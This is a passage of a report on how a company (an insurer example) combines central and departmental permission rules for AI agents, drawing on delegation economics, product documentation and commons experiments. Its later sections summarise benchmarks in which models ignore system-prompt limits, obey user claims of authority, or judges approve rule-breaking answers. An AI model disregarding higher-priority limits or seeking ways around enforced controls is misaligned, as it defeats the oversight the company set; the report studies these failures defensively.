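Narrower permissions left 23% of the tasks missing at least one permission they needed. The exposure measure counts these missing permissions as reductions in risk, so the 84.4% figure overstates the benefit. In a real company, somebody would have to grant the missing permissions or do the work by hand.

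Noyan also tested bans on risky combinations, such as an agent that can both read a database and contact outside websites. When the bans applied to every department, they removed a permission in 7 of the 100 cases. Six of those removals were mistakes, which caused five additional tasks to fail. In some of these tasks, analysts were adding outside data to internal reports, which company policy expressly allowed. Exempting the departments whose work required a combination eliminated the extra failures. But with the exemptions, the bans never took effect on these ordinary requests, so the test showed that they were harmless but not whether they were useful.

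McElheran (2014), in *Delegation in Multi‐Establishment Firms*, studied who decides on IT purchases, an older kind of technology decision, in real companies with several sites. Sites tended to have that authority where they had better information than headquarters or where adapting to local conditions was especially valuable. Headquarters tended to keep it where coordination within the firm was more valuable. Most firms were neither fully centralized nor fully decentralized, and authority often differed between sites of the same firm.

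A 2010 working paper of the same name, *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms*, adds that sites with a large share of the firm's sales were much more likely to decide for themselves, while sites that resembled each other were more often centrally controlled. The model predicts this, since similar sites need similar decisions, but it doesn't as easily explain why larger firms and those with large IT budgets centralized more. McElheran thinks the result on firm size is a reason to consider agency costs, the costs of managers pursuing their own interests, which correspond to a larger b.

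These associations describe how firms divided authority, not which division worked better. A site with high sales may also have bargaining power unrelated to what it knows. The variation within firms is the most useful finding for the insurer because it suggests that claims and marketing need not have the same amount of discretion.

### Where the model misleads

The risk office has to know b to set the right limit, and a unit that wants more freedom is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose the office sets a limit of 0.8 because it believes marketing's bias is 0.2, when it is really 0.4. The loss is 0.088, slightly more than under one central rule. The opposite mistake, a limit of 0.6 for a unit with a bias of 0.2, produces a loss of 0.040, the same as full discretion. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* examines whether a centre in this position should offer different terms to different agents,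 and finds that it should set the same cap for everyone if large errors hurt it enough. This supports common limits even when the office suspects that its units differ.

The unit may also know less than it does in the model. Kováč and Krähmer model an expert whose information is correct with probability p and otherwise pure noise, and who can't tell which. Discretion then helps only if b is below p/2. With p at 0.6 and b at 0.2, the best limit falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.076, barely below the loss under a central rule. When a unit has just received a new agent, its staff know their own work well but may have little idea how the agent behaves, and they have no reason to say so. Kováč and Krähmer point out that when only the expert knows how good its information is, an expert with poor information would claim to have good information to get the larger range.

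Autonomy is not really a continuous scale either, since a permission has only three settings, and that can help. Anesi and Seidmann study cases where only a few situations are possible. Suppose there are three, equally likely, with right levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the office permits exactly those levels. A unit with a bias of 0.2 wants 0.2 in the first situation, but it picks 0 because 0 is closer to that than 0.5 is. It also picks the company's preferred level in the other two situations, so the loss is zero. If the unit asked for something in between and the office added a setting at 0.2, the unit would pick that instead of 0 in the first situation. The coarse menu works this well only when there are few kinds of case. If the right level t can take any value between 0 and 1, the same three settings lose 0.061.

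Rare disasters weaken the argument more. In the model, the worst error causes a loss of 1. With b at 0.2, discretion under the limit of 0.8 reduces the loss per decision by 0.054 compared with one central rule. If any level above 0.5 also carries a small chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, that benefit can disappear. The unit chooses such a level in 70% of cases, so a chance of one in 13,000 each time is enough to cancel the reduction.

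Local knowledge is also weakest here. After 1,000 decisions at those odds, a unit would still have about a 93% chance of having seen no disaster, and its staff could sincerely report that the permission was safe. A central office that collects incidents from every unit, and from other companies, may know more about the danger than the staff who use the agent every day.

The model can account for some spillovers. If autonomy at level d harms other departments by s × d, the company's preferred level falls from t to t − s/2, and the best limit falls from 1 − b to 1 − b − s. With b and s both at 0.2, the limit drops from 0.8 to 0.6. If s rises to 0.6 and b stays at 0.2, the limit is 0.2, the lowest level the unit ever wants, so no discretion remains.

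This works only if each unit's spillover doesn't depend on what the others do. At the insurer, marketing's emails might do no harm on a quiet day but push the shared domain over the mail providers' threshold when claims is also sending thousands of letters. No limit on marketing alone is right for both days. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek consider companies whose decisions must fit both local conditions and one another, and note that many firms centralize when the need for coordination grows. The insurer could centralize on a smaller scale by capping the total number of emails and leaving their content to the units.

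### Sorting the insurer's decisions

The risk office can't measure b or s, but it can sort decisions by what the unit knows, who else a mistake would harm, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Decision | Local knowledge | Spillover | Reversible? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a claim's status without asking | High | Low | Yes, quickly | Claims |
| Run code in a test environment | High | Low if isolated | Yes | Software |
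| Use the compute allowance | High on urgency | High | Lost time is not | Centre sets shares and priorities, units choose jobs |
| Send an approved campaign without checking each message | High on content, low on the domain's standing | High | No | Marketing, under a central cap on volume |
| Open a medical report | High | Falls on customers | No | Centre sets the loosest rule, claims may tighten it |
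| Change the live customer database | Medium | High | Partly, from backups | Centre, though software may ban its own agents from it |
| Give claims data to marketing's agents | Low | Falls on customers | No | Centre |

When the unit knows much more than the centre and a mistake would be contained and reversible, the office should let the unit override the default in either direction. A central rule would add little, and someone will notice most errors in time to correct them. When a mistake would be irreversible and harm others, a central limit is better even if it blocks some useful work. The office can often split the difficult decisions between these two cases, giving each part to whoever knows more about it. Marketing knows whether a campaign is any good, for instance, but not how close the email domain is to being treated as a source of spam.

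Whether an action can be reversed depends on its volume as well as its type. A claims handler can correct one wrong status in a minute. But if an agent with the same permission changes 4,000 statuses overnight and the system automatically sends customers letters in the morning, the changes become irreversible. The claims unit's freedom to update records should therefore come with a limit on how many an agent may change before a person checks a sample.

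The office should also doubt a unit's claim to know best about a decision whose effects fall outside that unit. Marketing may sincerely believe that claim dates and amounts are harmless. Claims handlers might realize that this data can reveal an illness, but they don't see what marketing's agents do with it.

The company can move some decisions into the local category by changing the systems around them. If the mail software held every campaign for an hour before sending it, marketing could cancel a bad one, and the risk office could loosen the rule on approvals. A separate domain for marketing would keep its mistakes from blocking emails about claims. Both changes cost money and the delay would annoy marketing, but neither requires the office to know more about campaigns.

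## How central and local permissions are combined

After the insurer's risk office and its units write their rules, software has to combine them into one decision each time an agent tries to act. Depending on the combining rule, the same three settings can let an agent send an email, make it ask first, or block the email.

### From a request to a decision

Suppose an employee handles claims in the mornings and writes newsletters with the marketing team in the afternoons. When her agent tries to email a customer, the model produces a request to call the email tool. Before the tool runs, the software has to find the policies that cover her, pick out the rules that match the action, and combine them.

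Central policy can reach a machine by several routes, and some of it may be ignored. For Claude Code, Anthropic ranks four sources from highest to lowest priority: settings that a server delivers, policies from the company's device-management system, settings files on the machine, and a part of the Windows registry that users can edit. By default, Claude Code uses the first source that contains any policy and ignores the rest, apart from a few settings that it reads from every source administrators control. If the risk office delivers one policy from the server and the IT department puts another in a file, most of the IT department's policy has no effect. Administrators can instead merge the sources, which combines their lists and applies the strictest value for locks.

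The next step is to match the agent's action against the rules. In the programming agent Kiro, a rule names a type of action, such as fetching web pages, and can add patterns and exclusions. If an administrator bans web fetching but excludes one site, the user's own rules apply to that site, because an exclusion only lifts the ban and doesn't grant permission.

Patterns match only the cases their author anticipated. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AgenticRei, that matches by category instead. A ban on reading health information also covers a genetic test result, because the system classifies genetic test results as health information. That would suit the insurer's limit on medical records, as long as somebody classifies each new type of record correctly.

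The software then combines the rules that matched. In some systems, the result depends on the order in which the rules are read. Claude Code lets several teams keep their parts of a central policy in separate files, which it reads alphabetically. When two files give different values for a setting that can have only one, the later file's value applies, so a file called "20-security" overrides "10-telemetry". Other systems apply the strictest or the loosest of the matching rules, so the order doesn't affect the result.

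### Four combining rules and one employee

Let deny be 0, ask be 1 and allow be 2, so that a higher number means more freedom for the agent. The main combining rules are then easy to define:

- Deny wins: take the minimum of all the settings that apply.
- Least restrictive wins: take the maximum.
- Most local wins: take the setting from the lowest layer that has one, and ignore the layers above.
- Lower layers may only tighten: at each layer, take the minimum of that layer's setting and the result from the layer above.

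At the insurer, the default for emailing an outsider is "ask". Marketing has changed it to "allow", and claims has changed it to "deny" because it wants a person to send every letter. The table lists the results for someone who works only in marketing, someone who works only in claims, and the employee who belongs to both.

| Combining rule | Marketing only | Claims only | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
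| Deny wins | Ask | Deny | Deny |
| Least restrictive wins | Allow | Ask | Allow |
| Most local wins | Allow | Deny | Tie between allow and deny |
| Lower layers may only tighten | Ask | Deny | Tie between ask and deny |

The ties arise because the last two rules compare layers and both teams are on the same layer, so the company needs a second rule to break them. Under "most local wins", the employee's agent gets max(2, 0) = 2, or allow, if the looser team's setting applies, and min(2, 0) = 0, or deny, if the stricter team's does. Under "lower layers may only tighten", marketing's allow is already reduced to min(1, 2) = 1, or ask, so the choice is between ask and deny.

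The columns for a single team matter more to most employees. When deny wins, marketing can't permit more than the default does, so the default is really a central limit. When the least restrictive setting wins, claims can't permit less, so its ban has no effect. "Most local wins" is the only one of the four that lets a unit change the default in either direction. Used alone, though, it would also let marketing change the rule on medical records.

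A company that wants both limits and defaults can combine two of the rules:

decision = min(L, t)

Here L is the central limit for the action, and t is the unit's own setting, or the default if the unit has none. With L at 2, marketing's agents can send emails freely. If the risk office lowers L to 1 after complaints about spam, marketing's agents have to go back to asking first, while the claims department keeps its ban. Like the best arrangement in the delegation model, this rule sets a ceiling and allows discretion below it.

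When an employee belongs to two teams whose rules conflict, the company can apply either the looser rule or the stricter one. If the looser rule applies, joining a second team can only give people more freedom, so a claims handler could escape the ban on emails by joining marketing. If the stricter rule applies, marketing's staff might become reluctant to help out in claims, because joining a second team could only reduce their freedom. Neither approach suits an employee who does both jobs and needs marketing's rule for newsletters and claims' rule for letters. The software can't determine from her list of teams which job the agent is doing, but it could if she had a separate agent for each job and remembered to use the right one.

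### How six products do it

Current products mostly govern programming agents rather than customer emails, but their combining rules would settle the insurer's case quite differently.

GitHub introduced team settings for its Copilot agents in 2026. The enterprise marks which settings teams may override, and the rest stay locked. In one of GitHub's examples, members of an "AI Pioneers" team may skip the agent's permission prompts while everyone else keeps the enterprise default. Someone in several teams gets the least restrictive team value for each setting the enterprise hasn't locked. The employee's agent could therefore send the email, unless the enterprise had locked that setting.

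Under JetBrains' *AI policies*, the October 2026 guide to its administration console, the stricter team's setting would apply. A custom policy replaces the default even when it is looser, but if two custom policies conflict, the more restrictive value applies, except for spending limits. However, once a custom policy has its own value for a setting, that setting stops following the default, even if the two values are identical. If the claims team had confirmed "ask" as its own choice, it would stay on "ask" even if the risk office later changed the default to "deny" after an incident.

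Cognition, which makes the Devin agents, avoids ties by applying to each user only the overrides of the organization within the enterprise that pays for that user's agents. If no administrator has assigned one and the enterprise has no default, Devin generally picks the first organization the user gained access to. Whether the employee's agent can send emails might therefore depend on which team she joined first. Cognition recommends that administrators assign one explicitly.

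An override in Devin also replaces the enterprise's whole list, so an organization that means only to tighten its rules could loosen them by accident. If the enterprise bans ten commands and an organization overrides the list to ban an eleventh, the first ten bans no longer apply there unless someone copies them into the new list.

Factory's *Enterprise Controls & Managed Settings* comes closest to min(L, t). When layers conflict, the highest one decides what Factory calls hard controls, and the most local one decides session defaults within those controls. A company could cap its agents' autonomy at medium and set the default to low, and users could choose medium but not high. The layers between the organization and the user correspond to folders of code, not teams. The employee would therefore get marketing's defaults in marketing's folder and claims' defaults in claims' folder, which fits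 her two jobs better than a tie-break would.

Factory merges most lists across layers, which tightens the rules for lists of banned commands and loosens them for lists of always-allowed commands. Factory denies commands on its "blocklist", but despite the name, a command on its "denylist" still runs if the user approves it, so the denylist contains what this report calls ask rules.

Kiro lets administrators write only deny and ask rules, and the stricter of the administrator's rule and the user's rule wins. An administrator's "ask" can therefore tighten a user's rule but never loosen it. Claude Code also gives central settings priority, but developers can add their own allow rules unless an administrator turns on a setting that makes Claude Code ignore them. Administrators can treat groups differently by deploying a different settings file to each. According to Anthropic's guide to managed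 settings, Enterprise customers can also have separate server-delivered settings for each group, but Anthropic's guide to server-delivered settings lists this as unsupported.

| Product | Can a unit loosen a central default? | When two units disagree | The employee's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, if the enterprise marks it as overridable | The looser team wins | Allow |
| JetBrains | Yes | The stricter policy wins | Deny |
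| Devin, from Cognition | Yes | The organization that pays wins | Allow or deny |
| Factory | Session defaults only | The folder in use decides | Allow in one folder, deny in the other |
| Kiro | No | Administrators choose which file each machine gets | Ask or deny |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | Only where central settings leave room | Administrators choose which file each group gets | Depends on the file |

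The products also differ in who can write a unit's rules. In Devin, administrators within an organization can override the enterprise's settings, and in Factory the people who maintain a folder of code can write its defaults. GitHub keeps team settings in a central repository, where the enterprise can let users propose changes. JetBrains' custom policies are kept in the company's administration console, so a single office could easily write them all.

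### Whether a permission may beat a prohibition

Two papers from 2026 take opposite positions on overrides. In MAPL, the language that Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose for AI agents, lower layers may only tighten. A policy has three parts: the resources it allows (R), the resources it denies (D), and constraints such as numerical limits (C). Two policies combine as follows:

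- R = R₁ ∩ R₂, so both must allow a resource.
- D = D₁ ∪ D₂, so either can deny it.
- C takes the stricter constraint. If the company permits 1,000 emails a day, the department 200 and the team 500, the limit is 200.

An "ask" is treated as a constraint, because a policy can require signed proof that an earlier step, such as an approval, happened. For the employee, the default requires approval and marketing's policy can't remove that requirement, but claims' policy denies the email altogether, so the result is deny.

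Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can never enlarge what an agent may do. Each addition can only shrink the set R, enlarge the set D or tighten C. So if the top policy denies something, no combination of lower policies can permit it. This lets the risk office find out what an agent will never be allowed to do by reading its own policy. If units could override that policy, the office would also have to read theirs, and reread them after every change.

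That is why MAPL forbids overrides. For emergencies, Rajagopalan and Rao suggest temporary groups whose membership expires. But those groups' policies combine in the same way, so they can't allow anything that a higher policy denies. Whoever writes the top policy has to anticipate what an emergency might require and avoid denying it.

Joshi and colleagues think real organizations need more than this. A company may prohibit the export of regulated data while a project has permission to export one dataset and a court orders the release of another. In AgenticRei, which uses an older policy language called Rei, a higher-order rule can rank a particular permission above a particular prohibition. Their example bans all exports of regulated data but makes an exception for an agent with a credential from a compliance authority that the policy names. Because the ranking is part of the policy, a higher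 authority can set rules about who may change it.

Joshi and colleagues contrast this with three established systems for writing access rules, none of which can rank one named rule above another as AgenticRei does. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. OPA resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads policies, and XACML uses a combining procedure chosen for each set of policies.

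The two approaches are more similar than they seem. The risk office could write the exception into the prohibition by banning exports that lack a credential from the compliance authority. MAPL could express that as required proof, and every export decision in the example would be the same. The approaches differ in who has to act. A built-in exception requires the author of the prohibition to foresee the case or rewrite the rule, while a ranking lets someone else add a permission later and place it above the prohibition without changing it. This is more convenient for units and more dangerous for the centre, so a company that uses rankings needs strict control over who can write them.

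Nested rule-making can treat some central rules as fixed limits and others as defaults that units may change. A pure MAPL system can't express a central default that a unit may loosen, because its theorems rule out loosening. Under min(L, t), those guarantees still hold for the central limit L, while units can move t freely below it. The only remaining dispute is whether anyone may break a central limit in a particular case, which is a matter for exceptions and the people who grant them.

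Neither system proves that its rules are good. The MAPL proofs assume that the checking software works and that agents can't bypass it. AgenticRei is a prototype that only simulates credential checks. The AgenticRei paper also lists as unsolved the problem of formally letting a lower authority extend a higher authority's rules without overriding them, which is close to what a nested system needs.

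### When a policy is missing or broken

Letting the strictest rule win handles conflicts safely, but not missing policies. If one layer has no policy, the minimum of the remaining settings is the same as if that layer were set to allow (2), since min(2, x) = x. In MAPL, likewise, a missing policy adds no constraint. AgenticRei instead denies the action if a rule is missing, the check takes too long or anything else fails.

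If an administrator's policy file for Kiro has a formatting error, Kiro blocks every tool call until somebody fixes or removes the file. It also rejects the whole file if it contains an unknown field, so that typing "effct" for "effect" can't silently disable a ban. But if a rule covers a type of action Kiro doesn't recognize, Kiro shows a warning and skips the rule, so that newer policies will load on older versions. A ban on a new kind of action may therefore do nothing on a machine that hasn't been updated.

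Factory treats a broken settings file on a machine as an empty policy and logs the failure. Factory says this avoids silently bypassing the administrator's policy, but an empty policy presumably contains none of the central limits. The log helps only if someone reads it before the agent does harm.

Claude Code runs without a central settings file if there is none on the machine, but refuses to start if the file exists and is invalid. If the operating system denies access to the file and there is no other central policy, Claude Code starts anyway and records the problem. If only a list of denied or ask-first actions is unreadable, it also withholds the allow rules from the same policy, so that they don't apply without the restrictions meant to accompany them.

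Settings that come from a server can also arrive late. Anthropic warns that on some first launches, a session is briefly open before the central restrictions load. If the download fails, Claude Code normally uses its last saved copy, or runs without a server policy if the machine has never received one. Administrators can require a fresh download at every start, but then nobody can start Claude Code while the server is unreachable. In Devin, changes can take up to 15 minutes to reach users.

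Blocking everything is safer for the insurer's customers unless it stops the claims department from working. The risk office could require an up-to-date policy for agents that can open medical reports or send email, and let an agent that only tests code keep using an old one. It should also try a deliberately broken policy file on a spare machine, because it can't tell from the word "managed" whether the agent will be blocked or carry on.

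### Rules written as instructions

Teams write many rules as plain text in instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, rather than as settings. Programming agents load these files into the model's context along with the user's request. The files can also be nested, with one for the whole project and others for the folders inside it.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, found several ways of combining central and local instructions. Codex joins the instruction files from the project's top folder down to the current one, so the most local instructions come last. They take precedence only by position, because the earlier text remains. OpenCode uses the first type of file it finds. Mistral Vibe adds a nested file only when the agent reads something in that file's folder. Different agents can thus receive different instructions from the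 same set of files.

Sometimes the presence of one file keeps Claude Code from reading another. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a programmer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops reading the shared instructions without warning. A programmer who only wanted to record personal preferences could therefore cause it to ignore the team's rules.

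When the files do load together, the model receives both sets of instructions and has to work out which to follow if they conflict. For example, the central file might include an instruction to ask before emailing outsiders, while marketing's file includes one to email them without asking. Such instructions can't be combined by taking a minimum or maximum.

AI developers train models to follow an order of authority in such cases. In OpenAI's version, the rules of the model's developer come first, then those of the organization that deploys it, then the user's requests. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the order of message types as system, developer, user and tool. Text from a tool, such as a web page or an incoming email, ranks last because anyone might have written it.

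This order has too few levels for a large company. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that models give equal authority to all instructions in the same type of message. The insurer's risk office, its marketing department and a single team are all part of the deploying organization. If their rules go into the same message, the built-in order doesn't rank one above another.

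### Whether models obey the higher instruction

An agent has to follow its instructions before conflicts between them matter. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 changes that agents made to real software projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. About a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change and so could score only 0% or 100%, which exaggerates that split. The method also can't detect whether an agent obeyed an instruction that leaves no trace in the code, such as an instruction to run a linter (a program that checks code for errors).

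An agent sometimes appears to obey a rule when it would have done the same thing without it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on programming tasks, with rules spread across system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and user requests. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules. Every model did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, on rules that went against what models usually do without instructions. Local rules are often of this kind, because a unit has little reason to write down what the agent already does. The exact scores are uncertain because an AI judge helped decide most of them and a different judge often disagreed.

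*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites work by McMillan in which agents followed their instruction files less closely as a session went on.

Tests in which system and user instructions conflict have given mixed results. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) discusses earlier experiments in which models frequently ignored the priority of system instructions but readily complied when a message claimed authority or expertise. An employee who writes "the head of compliance has approved this" might therefore have more influence than the actual head of compliance, whose rule is in the system prompt.

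In a larger test in July 2026, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system's instruction over the user's in 84.6% of cases, and the user's over text from a tool in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Without a conflict, the averages were above 96%, so most of the failures came from the conflict itself.

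How often models obeyed depended heavily on the type of rule. They obeyed 89.5% of the time when the system prompt banned a single tool, but only 53.2% of the time when it banned every tool. A total ban is the simplest central limit to write, but it was one of the least reliable in this test. The best models did much better, and GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on every tool restriction in the system prompt.

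Wording helps too. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore override attempts raised average compliance with system instructions from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of cases. Training can also help. After Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Not every model gives the system prompt special weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a test in which eight models received two opposing instructions, either in separate system and user messages or together in one user message. Three models favored an instruction more when it was in the system message. Three others, two Llama models and a Qwen model, followed the system instruction less than the single-message results predicted.

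The conflict test by Huang and colleagues is more informative about nested rules. Across nine older models, system prompts, project files and user requests tied for precedence. At the insurer, the company's instructions, a team's file and an employee's passing request would therefore carry about the same weight. The test used only four pairs of conflicting rules, so other rules might produce a different order.

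Zhang and colleagues tested models with more levels, using 853 tasks with up to 12. They labelled each instruction with a privilege number and told the model that the lower number wins. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. In a separate comparison that kept the number of winning instructions fixed, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points as the number of levels rose from 6 to 12.

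Those scores understate how well the models handle any one conflict, because a single mistake fails the whole task. The programming tasks had about six winning instructions each, so a model that independently got each one right 92% of the time would pass only 61% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 reached 60.9% on them with more reasoning. Most companies also have fewer than 12 layers. A more worrying result is that, for five of six models, slightly changing the privilege numbers while keeping their order changed whether at least 8% of tasks passed. Software that compared the numbers would not be affected by such changes.

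### What to enforce outside the model

Newer models than these are already in use and may do better, but a central limit has to hold in rare cases as well as usual ones. If the best overall score in the test by McCauley and colleagues carried over to the insurer, 1,000 conflicts would still produce about 22 failures. That would be an excellent result for an instruction about the layout of a letter, but it could mean 22 breaches of a rule against sending medical records outside the company.

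Using a second model to check the first is a limited safeguard, because the second may also favor the user's instructions over the system prompt and approve the first model's mistakes. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that models acting as judges often preferred answers that followed the user but violated the system prompt. On examples where the two frequently conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

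The insurer should therefore put its central limits into software that checks each action before it happens, as both MAPL and AgenticRei do. Repeating the limits in the agent's instructions is also worthwhile, so that the agent doesn't waste time on blocked actions or look for a way around the limits.

But software can't enforce every rule. It can stop marketing's agent from opening a claim file or sending more than 500 emails a day, but it can't reliably detect whether an email misleads a customer about what a policy covers. The rule against misleading customers has to remain an instruction, even though it protects outsiders and the centre should set it. The risk office could require a person to approve each new campaign template and let the agent fill in only names and dates. The mail software could then check part of the rule.

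## What keeps rule-makers answerable to the units under their rules

Software that enforces central limits makes them hard for an agent to evade, but it also gives more power to whoever writes them. If the insurer's risk office bans something useful by mistake, nobody in claims can correct the mistake by interpreting the rule sensibly. The office has a reason to listen to the units if they can help make the rules or if they can leave. Economists have used experiments on shared resources to test the effects of helping to make the rules. A recent model examines leaving, but it applies less easily to a firm.

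### A quota that villagers had no part in

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) reports on a game that 112 people played in rural Colombia, in places where households depend on nearby forests. In each round, each player in a group of eight privately chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, and worked for a wage the rest of the time. Collecting more wood usually earned the player more but spoiled the water for everyone. The group earned the most if each player chose 1 month. If all eight considered only their own earnings, each would choose 6, and the group would earn about 24% of its maximum. Players were paid in cash based on their results, and the average player earned slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

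The temptation to take more months was large. If seven villagers took 2 months each, the eighth could earn 776 points by taking 8. Taking only 3 would lower that person's score by 124 points and raise each of the others' scores by 71.

All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds in silence. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still couldn't talk, but they had a quota of 1 month. Each villager had a 1-in-16 chance of an audit in each round, and anyone caught over the quota lost 100 points for every extra month. The expected fine was 6.25 points per extra month, too little to make a selfish player comply. In theory, though, the fine should have reduced the selfish choice from 6 months to 5 and raised earnings by 73%.

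| | Quota, no talking | Talking, no quota |
|---|---|---|
| Average months of firewood before the change | 4.32 | 4.39 |
| Months below the selfish choice, last three rounds before | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| Months below the selfish choice, last three rounds after | 1.66 | 4.37 |
| Points per round before | 377 | 370 |
| Points per round after | 449 | 471 |

The quota worked well at first. Villagers averaged 2.60 months over the first three rounds, but 4.13 over the last three, about the same as before the quota. In those last three rounds they earned 366 points each, compared with 403 just before the quota began. The groups that could talk averaged 3.53 months, and their improvement lasted.

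Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the quota crowded out the villagers' concern for one another. Their argument depends on how the fine changes a selfish villager's choice. By their payoff formula, if the other seven villagers spend a total of 34 months gathering wood, a selfish villager spends 8 months without the fine and 5 with it. Villagers who cared about their neighbours as much as before should therefore have taken less wood once they also risked a fine, but by the end the villagers were taking no less than they used to.

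This is suggestive, but villagers who ignored such a small fine would have produced much the same results. Five groups are also very few. One moved further from selfish play under the quota and was earning 641 points a round by the end, while the other four moved closer to it and dropped from 373 to 296. No group continued in silence without a quota, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if the rules had stayed the same.

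### The same rule, chosen or imposed

The Colombian groups could not choose their own quota. The experiment compared an imposed rule with conversation, so it does not show whether people behave worse under a rule because somebody else wrote it.

In a laboratory experiment, Abatayo and Lynham (2016), in *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons*, compared groups that chose their regulations with groups that had the same regulations imposed on them. They found no difference in how much the groups took. They also found no difference between weak outside regulation and none, once they had controlled for a possible confound. A difference appeared only when the groups that chose their rules could also talk and the groups with imposed rules could not. Choosing had made no difference by itself, so talking is the likelier cause, perhaps in combination with choosing.

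Taking part may still matter because it changes which rule people get. In *Can Common Ownership Prevent the Tragedy of the Commons?*, Puzon and Willinger had groups decide how much of a resource to protect before competing for the rest. Groups that voted protected the resource more often than groups in which one member decided. Abatayo and Lynham couldn't have detected this kind of benefit because they deliberately kept the rules identical.

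The insurer would therefore gain little from asking claims handlers to approve a rule the risk office has already written. Consulting them is more promising if their answers can change the rule, or if the process gets claims and marketing talking to each other.

A deny rule blocks an agent's action regardless of who wrote it, so crowding out, if it happens, would affect the staff's motives rather than the agents'. Staff decide whether to report a near miss, how carefully to read an approval request and whether to look for a way around the rule.

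### Proposing a change

Companies can let staff propose changes to permission files, as GitHub's customers can with their team settings. If everyone can read and comment on the proposals, the marketing team will find out that the claims team wants a lower limit on emails, and the two can discuss it. They wouldn't find out from a private form that goes straight to the risk office. Even a good comment thread is a poor substitute for the three minutes the Colombian villagers had together after every round.

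Someone also has to write the proposal. *Competitive Lobbying over Common Pool Resource Regulations* reports an experiment in which users of a shared resource could pay to move a badly set cap. Their contributions moved caps in the right direction, but too little. Everyone benefited from a better cap, so the users who cared less about it left the lobbying to those who cared more. The shortfall was worst when the cap needed to be lowered.

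The same thing could easily happen with agent permissions. A marketer who gets an approval step removed saves time every day, so she will spend an afternoon writing the proposal. A tighter cap on emails helps all three units only slightly, so nobody has much reason to propose it. If the risk office waits for proposals, it will probably hear far more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too loose. It could correct for this by making someone in each unit responsible for proposing a tighter rule after a near miss.

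### When staff hold a veto

The risk office can ignore a proposal, but in Germany it may be unable to ignore the works council, which employees elect to represent them. The most relevant provision, quoted by the law firm Luther, covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court applies it more broadly, to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever its purpose. An agent that works through employees' accounts and logs each request would usually qualify, because its log shows what those employees did.

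The employer then has to reach an agreement before putting the system into productive use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). Without one, the works council can ask a court to stop the rollout or suspend a system already in use. A court may also find that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system.

Germany's Works Constitution Act sets out what happens when an employer and a works council can't agree. Each side appoints the same number of members to a conciliation committee, with an independent chair who votes only if the first vote is tied. On matters that require agreement, the committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice, but on these matters its terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them, so the employer can't get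 out of an unwelcome rule just by giving notice. The Act also treats outside expertise as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, which should make the council less dependent on the employer's account of the system.

This is much stronger than a right to make proposals, but it protects different interests from those at stake between the insurer's units. A works council represents employees to the employer. It might restrict how managers use the log of marketing's approvals, but it has no particular reason to settle a dispute between marketing and claims over the email domain, and customers don't elect it. Noerr also describes the monitoring provision as a right of defence. For example, once an employer decides to introduce electronic time recording, the council has a say in its form.

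Employers' advisers complain about the burden. Luther accuses some councils of obstruction for its own sake. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) warns that a bad agreement can lock a company into terms that are hard to uphold, and recommends agreements on categories of AI use because individual tools get replaced. That seems sensible for agent permissions too, since an agreement about "agents that can read personnel files" will outlast one that names a product. Covington expects reforms meant to make introducing AI easier and faster while respecting co-determination, so some of these rights may change.

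An early case, before the Hamburg Labour Court in January 2024, shows a limit to the veto. An employer had let its staff use ChatGPT voluntarily and had sent out guidelines and a manual. The group works council objected that this violated its rights, as Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) recounts. Keßenich's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* reports that the court held that the employer needed no consent as long as employees used private accounts. A company therefore needs the council's agreement for an agent that it can log and restrict, but may not need it for private accounts that it can barely see. This gives the company an awkward incentive to prefer private accounts.

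### How large a group can get before leaving stops working

If members can leave, the centre has a reason to treat them well even when they have no say in its rules. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model agents that form groups to share a fixed cost. One member of each group, the centre, makes decisions for the others, its delegates. It can exploit a delegate for its own gain, and the delegate may then leave. The model has seven symbols:

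- m is the number of members, including the centre.
- κ is the group's fixed cost per round, which all members share equally.
- ℓ is what each delegate loses per round by giving up control.
- d is what the centre gains, and the delegate loses, in each round of exploitation.
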